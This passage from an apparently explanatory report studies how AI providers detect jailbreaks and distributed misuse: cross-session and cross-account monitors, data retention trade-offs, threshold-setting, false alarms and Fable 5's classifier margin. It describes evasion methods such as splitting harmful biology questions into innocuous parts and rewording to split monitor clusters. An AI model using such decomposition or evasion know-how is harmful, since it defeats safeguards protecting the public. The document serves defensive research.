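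In one example, the agent commits to sending a deceptive email at message 25 and sends stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A useful alarm must come after there is evidence of the attack but in time to stop the theft, so message 1 would be too early and message 71 too late. The median window for such an alarm in split tasks was ten messages, but every monitor was poor at raising its first alarm within it. The high AUROC is therefore better evidence that monitors can find these attacks in stored logs than that they can detect them in time to stop them.

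### Remembering a user's earlier requests

If a user starts a new conversation for each part of a task, a monitor that reads one conversation at a time reads only part of the task, as does a detector that reads one message at a time. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) measures how much attackers gain from splitting requests and tests a defence that takes earlier requests into account.

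Researchers wrote 50 harmful biology questions that well-guarded models refuse and weak models can't answer. In the attack they tested, a weak model without safeguards breaks a question into harmless-looking parts, sends them to a strong model and combines the answers. With GPT-5 as the strong model, the attack produced the correct answer 50.6% of the time. Asking directly worked 1.3% of the time, and the best of four ordinary jailbreak methods worked 18.7% of the time.

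The parts were also hard to detect individually. Llama Guard 3, a detector from Meta, had an AUROC of only 0.60 on them, compared with 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks. After further training on examples of the same attacks, it reached 0.76 on the parts and 0.89 on ordinary jailbreaks.

One defence is to have a classifier examine a user's most recent requests together. The classifier can read only a limited amount of text, so Brown and colleagues kept fewer than 100 requests. This worked well when about half the requests were harmful, but a user could push the harmful ones out of the record by sending enough harmless ones.

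A better version keeps the most suspicious requests instead of the latest. The detector scores every request in a history of 10 to 400, and the system saves up to 30 with the highest scores. A language model then reads the saved requests and decides whether the user is pursuing something harmful. The AUROC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the retrained Llama Guard as the judge, but from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model. Memory seems to help much more if the judge is good at working out how separate requests fit together.

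Large numbers of harmless requests still caused many more false alarms, since they increase the chance that some will score highly by accident and enter the saved list. The method also depends on the first detector, because a part that looks completely ordinary may never score highly enough to be saved. It works only if the provider can tell that all the requests came from the same user.

### What misuse reports show

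Companies have reported attacks that investigators could detect only by comparing many sessions. In a 2025 report, OpenAI described people who used its models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. They asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as honest applicants also do, so OpenAI had to examine many sequences of requests together to find the fraud.

Anthropic reported a more serious case in November 2025. Attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in an espionage campaign against about thirty victims. A separate program divided the work into small tasks that looked like ordinary security checks. Anthropic uncovered the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions, but only after the attackers had targeted the victims.

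Both cases show that a provider can detect misuse by comparing sessions, but neither shows how often this works, because companies can report only the campaigns they find.

### Comparing traffic across accounts

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tried to make these connections while an attack is still under way. Comparing every new request with every earlier one would take too long, so their monitor sorts requests into groups:

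1. An ordinary monitor gives the request a suspicion score.
2. The system computes an embedding of the request and places it in the group whose average embedding is most similar. If no group is similar enough, it starts a new one.
3. Each group keeps its most suspicious requests, whichever accounts they came from.
4. If the new request is very suspicious, or several moderately suspicious ones have built up in the group, a language model reads them together and decides whether they belong to one attack.

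The monitor added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic because its last step rarely ran. The researchers tested it on simulated attacks in which one model planned a hacking task and gave small pieces of it to other models. They hid these attacks among harmless conversations with AI agents and chatbots.

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
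|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Compares accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 10 | Judges each conversation alone | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Compares accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Judges each conversation alone | 55% | 1.47% |

The monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. But its advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew, and a large provider probably receives far more than 100 harmless conversations for every malicious one.

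Six testers who knew how the monitor worked then attacked it for two months, using 1,159 user IDs. They found that changing vocabulary could split one attack across several groups, so the researchers changed the system to examine related groups together. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variations of the same prompt under different IDs. A provider might be able to notice a new jailbreak the same way, when several accounts start sending similar suspicious prompts.

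Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, considered a service that doesn't know which user sent a request. TwinGate computes two embeddings of each request. One represents its ordinary meaning, and the other is trained so that parts of the same harmful plan are close together, even if they concern different subjects. If a request means nearly the same as an earlier one, the system repeats its earlier decision. Otherwise, it blocks the request if the second embedding is close enough to that of any earlier request.

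TwinGate blocked at least one part of 77% of the harmful plans while flagging fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. On average, the first block came at request 2.65, so the attacker had already received one or two answers. Those answers may leave out most of the information required for the plan, but they might be enough for an attacker who already knows the rest.

### Accounts and providers that nobody can connect

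Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied the limits of such systems in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. Suppose a security company and a criminal each use a new account to ask for the same harmless piece of code. If nothing in the provider's records connects the criminal's new account to his other accounts, the provider has no basis for treating the two requests differently.

The researchers proved that the outcome depends on how harmless users behave. If they usually return with familiar accounts while attackers keep creating new ones, a new account is a useful warning sign, although repeated attempts make it much less useful. If harmless users also arrive with new accounts, the provider can stop more attacks only by blocking more innocent requests. None of the ten defences tested, including an adapted version of TwinGate, gave robust protection while blocking no more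 than 1% of the harmless requests for the same pieces of code.

Sun and colleagues suggest getting information from outside the conversations. A provider could verify identities, make new accounts more expensive or control how people use the answers. Identity checks would make it harder to use a chatbot anonymously, and higher costs would exclude some legitimate users.

The problem is worse if someone divides the work between providers, since each has only part of the evidence. A model running on the user's own computer leaves no record with any provider. Companies could share warnings about suspected attacks, but sharing the conversations themselves would expose users' private information to more organisations.

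### Data retention and its costs

All these methods require a provider to keep some information from earlier requests. Many business customers had contracts for "zero data retention", under which the provider didn't store their prompts or the model's answers after processing them. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it began to keep these customers' prompts and answers for 30 days. It already kept data from its consumer products, so the policy didn't change for them.

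Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the company wants to look for patterns of misuse that appear only across many requests. Examples include attacks that send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one works, as well as espionage and data extortion campaigns. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the stored data allows the company to "research and mitigate jailbreaks". For example, if someone reports a jailbreak, investigators can search the previous month's logs for earlier uses.

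Anthropic says that by default none of its staff can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can get access for particular reasons, such as an automated warning, and the system records every access. The company deletes most data after 30 days but can keep flagged material longer, for up to two years according to Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*.

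Anthropic acknowledged that the change carried "real costs for us with customers". Reuters, citing The Verge, reported the day after the release that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the policy. The concern was that customer data and confidential information could end up with another company. Banks, hospitals and law firms may have legal duties that make the policy difficult to accept even if they trust Anthropic.

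OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) introduces a different approach, Private Safety Processing, which checks for risks across several interactions without letting OpenAI keep the content. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* gives the example of a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software, then asks in a later conversation about remote access or what security tools can detect. The data stays on the customer's own systems or in OpenAI's storage under customer-controlled encryption keys. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI receives only a narrowly defined safety signal.

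Anthropic later moved in the same direction. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that the company designed with more than 100 customers. Customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage, and automated warnings go to their staff instead of Anthropic's. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026. *Covered Models*, which covers releases up to Fable 5.2 in November, still lists 30 days as the default retention period but lets eligible businesses use the Fable models without data retention in the meantime.

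Customer-controlled storage should work well if a criminal has stolen an employee's password, because the customer also wants to stop the attack. It offers less protection if the customer is misusing the model. Storing each customer's data separately may also make it harder to find an attack that involves several customers, unless the system can compare data without revealing it. Even with full access, a 30-day record would not contain the early stages of a longer campaign.

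### Recognising a new method in a series of attacks

Stored attack prompts can also reveal that attackers have switched to an unfamiliar method. The program by Qian and colleagues described earlier raises an alarm if no known source explains the recent prompts in a series. One version, Persist-3, averages the last ten prompts.

For a new prompt *x* and a known source *k* with *n*ₖ recorded prompts, the p-value is:

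*p*ₖ(*x*) = (1 + number of recorded prompts at least as far away as *x*) / (*n*ₖ + 1)

The prompt's score against that source is −ln *p*ₖ(*x*), and the program averages the last ten scores:

*C*ₖ(*t*) = (1/10) × Σ −ln *p*ₖ(*x*ᵣ), for *r* = *t* − 9, …, *t*

It then keeps the lowest average:

*C*(*t*) = min over *k* of *C*ₖ(*t*)

It raises an alarm if *C*(*t*), *C*(*t* − 1) and *C*(*t* − 2) are all at or above a threshold τ.

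Suppose there are two known sources, A and B, and the threshold is 2. An attacker using A sends prompts that each score 1 against A and 4 against B. The attacker then switches to a new method whose prompts each score 3 against both sources. A score of 3 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.05.

| Prompts from the new method among the last ten | Average against A | Average against B | Lower average | Result |
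|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | Below the threshold |
| 4 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 1.8 | Below the threshold |
| 5 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | First crossing |
| 6 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 2.2 | Second crossing |
| 7 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 2.4 | Third crossing: alarm |

Because the program averages before it takes the minimum, a single source has to match all ten prompts, which can cause a false alarm when an attacker switches between known sources. If prompts from B score 4 against A and 1 against B, then during a switch from A to B the lower of the two averages would be 2.2, 2.5 and 2.2 for three prompts in a row. The threshold in this example is therefore too low. A higher threshold would prevent the false alarm but could miss new methods that are only slightly unusual.

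The detection rates given earlier, 45.8% for Persist-3 and 64.8% for the version that uses the whole history, come from tests with eleven attack methods and four models. Qian and colleagues treated one method at a time as unknown and set the threshold using only known sources. Persist-3 raised an alarm in 0.6% of the series that switched between known sources. Limiting the whole-history version to the last ten observations lowered its detection rate to 37.7%, so most of its advantage came from the longer memory.

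The methods hardest to detect resembled at least one known source. A detector trained on known jailbreaks may do better against these methods, so the two approaches could complement each other. The researchers added both versions to two existing detectors, MTK and Prompt Guard 2, a newer version of Meta's PromptGuard. After an alarm, the system sent every later prompt in the series for stricter review. The table shows the share of otherwise successful attacks that each combination stopped.

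| Existing detector | Alone | With Persist-3 | With the whole-history version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 39.7% | 47.1% | 49.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 30.4% | 37.4% | 40.0% |

The gains of 7 to 10 percentage points come from replaying recorded attacks on Llama 2 7B, an old model, and assume that the stricter review always prevents a harmful answer. Every 100 extra reviews stopped only five to eight additional attacks.

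The main limitation is still that the series must already consist of attack prompts. A recipe request probably resembles none of the known sources, so a series of ordinary prompts could trigger the alarm as easily as a new jailbreak. A provider could monitor accounts that have been used to attempt jailbreaks, but their owners may also send harmless prompts.

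## False alarms and where to set the threshold

Jailbreaks make up a tiny share of what a public chatbot receives, so even a very accurate detector can flag far more harmless prompts than attacks. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also lets through the attacks that look least like what the detector has learned.

### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Suppose a service receives ten million prompts a day, of which 1,000 are jailbreaks. Its detector matches the best result of Piet and colleagues, with a true positive rate of 99.7% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It catches 997 jailbreaks but also flags about 10,000 harmless prompts, so only about one alarm in eleven is real.

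The share of alarms that are real is called precision. If π is the share of prompts that are jailbreaks, then

precision = (π × true positive rate) / [π × true positive rate + (1 − π) × false positive rate]

About one in six prompts in Piet and colleagues' dataset was a jailbreak. At that rate, 99.5% of the detector's alarms would be real. On the imaginary service, only 9% would be, even with the same error rates, because jailbreaks are much rarer there.

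| False positive rate | Jailbreaks caught | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 997 | about 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.1% | 997 | about 10,000 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.01% | 997 | about 1,000 | 1 in 2 |

The table flatters the strictest setting, because a real detector would catch fewer jailbreaks there.

If staff worked eight-hour days and spent two minutes on each alarm, the service would need about 46 of them at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and about 420 at 1%. Refusing every flagged prompt automatically would save their wages, but users would have some harmless prompts refused. A programmer who sends 200 harmless prompts a day would get a mistaken refusal about every five days at 0.1%, and two a day at 1%.

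The provider also doesn't know how many jailbreaks it receives, since it can count only the ones it finds. If the true number were 100 a day instead of 1,000, only one alarm in a hundred would be real at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

### Why a threshold fails on real traffic

A developer usually sets the threshold by scoring a collection of harmless prompts and choosing a value that only a permitted share of them exceed. With 200 prompts and a 5% limit on false alarms, ten are allowed to score above the threshold, but with a 1% limit the threshold depends on the two or three highest scores. The method also relies on users' prompts scoring like those in the collection. Test collections often contain clear, self-contained instructions, while real users paste in half a document, change language or swear at the chatbot.

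*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on four detectors that use a model's internal activity. Two of them, MTK and a linear probe, were described earlier. GradSafe works out how training on a prompt would change the model, then compares those changes with the ones that known safe and unsafe prompts would produce. HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the model's hidden representations. For comparison, the paper included a simple filter that measures perplexity, or how improbable a text is as language. It tested all five on four open models with seven or eight billion parameters, using twelve families of published jailbreaks.

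The researchers set each threshold twice, aiming for a false positive rate of 5%. They first used 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and then about 1,000 real users' prompts from ToxicChat. With the Dolly threshold, MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of other harmless ToxicChat prompts, depending on the model. On WildChat, which also contains real users' prompts, the Dolly thresholds gave false positive rates above 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model.

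Dolly supplied both the prompts used to set the threshold and some of the harmless reference prompts for MTK and the probe. New Dolly prompts therefore scored unusually low, which made the threshold too low for prompts from other sources. The small size of the Dolly sample doesn't explain most of the false alarms. Chance could have raised the rate only to about 9%, and MTK produced fewer false alarms when the researchers set its threshold with equally small samples from ToxicChat.

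Setting the threshold on real prompts brought the false positive rate back to about 5%, but the detectors then caught fewer attacks. On Llama 2, MTK's average detection rate across the twelve families fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. For one automated attack, nanoGCG, it fell from 93% to 43%, though that test had only 42 prompts. MTK's designers had reported 95% for the same attack. They say they set their threshold using part of ToxicChat, but their released code leaves out that step, so Tehabsim and colleagues could not repeat the original test exactly.

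A developer can measure a classifier's real false alarm rate before users notice any mistakes by using shadow deployment, in which the classifier scores live traffic without blocking anything. Anthropic did this with the final version of its 2026 system, which flagged 0.05% of traffic.

### A high AUROC with few attacks caught

Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that it scores a random attack above a random harmless prompt. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, so the area includes thresholds that no public service could use, such as those that would block half of all harmless prompts.

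Suppose a developer tests a detector on 1,000 harmless prompts and a set of jailbreaks. Sixty of the harmless prompts score higher than every jailbreak, and the other 940 score lower than all of them. The AUROC is 0.94, which looks excellent. But a false positive rate of 5% allows only 50 false alarms, and the 50 highest scores all belong to harmless prompts, so the detector catches no jailbreaks. If the developer allowed a rate of 6%, the detector would catch every jailbreak.

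SAA is an attack that adds a specially chosen ending to a prompt. On Llama 2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 for SAA, but it caught only 11.4% of the SAA prompts at a measured false positive rate of 5.4%. It caught all of them when that rate was 7.6%.

The next table shows the share of several families that MTK caught with thresholds set on real users' prompts, again for a target of 5% false positives.

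| Attack family | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 11.4% | 0.2% | 100% | 2.6% |
| Translation into Zulu | 3.4% | 75.2% | 68.8% | 10.8% |
| AutoDAN | 93.6% | 95.6% | 10.8% | 74.4% |
| DrAttack, which splits up the request | 58.4% | 86.2% | 12.4% | 78.8% |
| PAIR | 76.8% | 82.8% | 90.6% | 72.6% |
| Jailbreaks collected from the internet | 96.3% | 93.8% | 93.8% | 72.5% |

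MTK was fairly consistent on the collected jailbreaks and on PAIR, but its results on the other attack families varied so much between models that a test on one model would poorly predict its results on another. An average across families would also hide weak results on individual families, which matters because an attacker needs only one family that works.

At a limit of 1%, detection fell much further. The ranges below cover the four models, with each model's figure averaged over the twelve families.

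| Detector | AUROC | Caught at 5% | Caught at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.912 to 0.962 | 55.4% to 74.2% | 12.5% to 36.9% |
| Linear probe | 0.881 to 0.950 | 40.3% to 70.5% | 18.8% to 41.6% |
| GradSafe | 0.786 to 0.947 | 35.0% to 69.7% | 17.8% to 22.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591 to 0.930 | 8.5% to 52.9% | 0.8% to 26.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 0.521 to 0.595 | 12.1% to 25.2% | 8.5% to 17.1% |

A defender who chose detectors by AUROC would have rejected the perplexity filter, the only one that worked on SAA. The filter's AUROC was barely better than chance, but on three of the four models it caught every SAA prompt at the 1% limit, while the internal detectors caught almost none. MTK on Llama 3 had the highest AUROC in the study, 0.962, but caught 17.4% of attacks at that limit.

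Adding examples of a missed attack to a detector's reference prompts can make it worse at detecting other attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's harmful reference prompts with prompts resembling SAA, then reset the threshold to keep false positives near 5%. On Llama 3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven attack families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection of SAA fell, and the average for the other families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%.

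All four models are small and old, and some of the detectors were adaptations of the originals. The attackers did not try to evade detection, so attackers who did might succeed more often. On the other hand, some missed prompts would have done no harm. The researchers read 40 answers that an automated judge had labelled harmful and found that only three gave help someone could act on.

### Fable 5's safety margin

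A developer may choose to accept more false alarms, as Anthropic did when it gave Fable 5 a wide safety margin by blocking requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, two of which it calls "dual use" because the same work can serve attackers or defenders.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power supplies | Block |
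| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a system to test it, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better control who has access |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow |

The safety margin consists mostly of low-risk dual-use requests, along with some benign ones. A request has to look clearly safe to get through. The publisher from earlier sections could do the same by blocking every question about the suspects' alibis as well as questions about the murderer. A reader whose jailbreak only just worked might then learn a suspect's alibi but not who the murderer is.

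This protects against exploits that make a request look slightly safer than it is, but it does little against one that hides the request completely, because the classifier would not place that request near the boundary. Anthropic says the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June had reached only the margin or, in some cases, ambiguous requests. The dispute over the Amazon report showed that not everyone accepts the company's view of what counts as minor.

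Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure includes correct blocks, so it is an upper limit on the disruption and not a false positive rate, as The Hacker News (2026) pointed out. It also counts sessions, which can contain many requests. If every session had twenty requests and the classifiers flagged them independently, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests. Other uses produced more blocks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded a switch to the older Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index.

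A false alarm does less harm when another model answers the blocked request than when the request is refused, which is one reason Anthropic could accept such a wide margin. But the user still loses the model they chose. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the conversation stays with the older model until the user switches back, and that the original request may then trigger the safeguards again. The classifiers also check files and search results, so text the user didn't write can cause a block. Companies that use Fable through Anthropic's API get no answer to a blocked request unless they have set up a fallback.

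Visible blocks also help attackers, who can keep changing a prompt until the warning disappears. For one group of requests outside cybersecurity and biology, Anthropic initially hid its safeguards from users. In a statement reposted by Willison, the company said hidden safeguards could be narrower and cause very few false positives, while visible ones had to withstand probing. It apologised for the secrecy and made the blocks visible.

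Anthropic did not say how many extra false alarms its new classifier caused after Fable 5 returned in July. The company said the technique in the Amazon report had exposed only routine defensive work, so users were getting extra false alarms to guard something it did not consider dangerous.

### Narrowing the margin

Anthropic set the widest margin for biology, blocking almost all biology questions at launch, because Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon and because harmful research can resemble medicine. Scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril, for example, by isolating toxic components of snake venom. The company said that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

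In August, an update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's list of permitted and blocked content, adding detailed exceptions for harmless uses, then generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Raising the threshold instead would have let through more dangerous requests along with the harmless ones. After the update, people who asked Fable 5 about symptoms or laboratory results were moved to another model less often. The size of the reduction suggests that most of the earlier blocks had stopped questions that Anthropic was willing to let Fable 5 answer. The company checked that the new classifier still generally blocked harmful and dual-use research, but it published no miss rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the update reduced security.

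Cybersecurity followed in September with the release of Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports both 60% fewer false positives and around 60% fewer interventions per session of its programming tool. These are different measures, because some interventions are correct. Part of the reduction came from a change of policy. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to have. A developer can therefore reduce blocks by redefining what it wants to stop, even if the classifier gets no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

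Customers had pressed the company to make these changes. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests to AI models, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

### A cheap check followed by a costlier one

In a cascade like Anthropic's, a first check that uses little compute passes suspicious prompts to a better one, so jailbreaks make up a larger share of the prompts the second check receives. Suppose the service with ten million prompts uses a first check that catches 99.9% of jailbreaks and flags 10% of harmless prompts. That check passes on 999 of the 1,000 jailbreaks and about a million harmless prompts, which raises the share of jailbreaks from one in 10,000 to about one in 1,000.

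A better classifier then examines only these prompts. If it catches 99.7% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the service gets 996 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones. If it had checked all the traffic, it would have raised about 100,000 false alarms.

This calculation assumes that the second classifier is at least as accurate on prompts the first one flagged as on other prompts. It is probably less accurate on them, because they include the harmless prompts that most resemble attacks. If it wrongly flagged 5% of them, there would be about 50,000 false alarms, and only one alarm in fifty would be real.

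The saving in compute is more certain. In the two-stage system Anthropic tested, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second, which received about 10% of traffic. If the first uses 1 unit per exchange and the second uses 3, the average is 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units, compared with 3 for running the second on everything.

The second check can't catch an attack that the first lets through. A developer who wants to catch new families of attack therefore needs a loose first threshold, which uses more computing time. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* gives its first check, a probe, two thresholds. The probe classifies prompts that score above or below both, and a language model examines those that score in between. Widening the gap sends more prompts to the language model and uses more computing time.

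### Who gets the false alarms

A detector tends to give a new family of jailbreaks lower scores than familiar ones, so catching it requires a lower threshold. The lower threshold also flags harmless prompts that already scored fairly high. If the detector guards against cyberattacks or biological weapons, these are mostly questions from people who work in security or biology, while people asking about unrelated topics such as cooking are unlikely to be affected.

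An average false positive rate can hide a concentration of false alarms in one kind of work. Suppose 1% of the harmless prompts on the imaginary service concern security work, and the detector wrongly flags 8% of those but only 0.02% of the others. The overall rate is still about 0.1%, but about 8,000 of the 10,000 daily false alarms fall on security work. A tester who sends 50 such prompts a day is blocked four times a day on average.

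Anthropic also tells Fable users to expect high fallback rates even for routine security tasks, and does not recommend the Fable models for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the model's safeguards block much less defensive coding than Fable 5's did, but more than those of the less capable Opus 5. In Fable's safeguards, a probe sends any traffic it flags as related to cybersecurity to a second, stricter check, so security professionals' work routinely goes through both.

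Better classifiers can't remove all of these false alarms, because a professional and a criminal may send the same request. Anthropic therefore offers looser safeguards to people and organisations it has vetted, through separate programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. If vetting keeps most attackers out, an alarm about an approved user is less likely to be real, which justifies a higher threshold for that group. The checks on identity and purpose then have to prevent some of the misuse that the classifier would otherwise have caught, and an attacker who steals an approved account would face weaker safeguards than an ordinary user.
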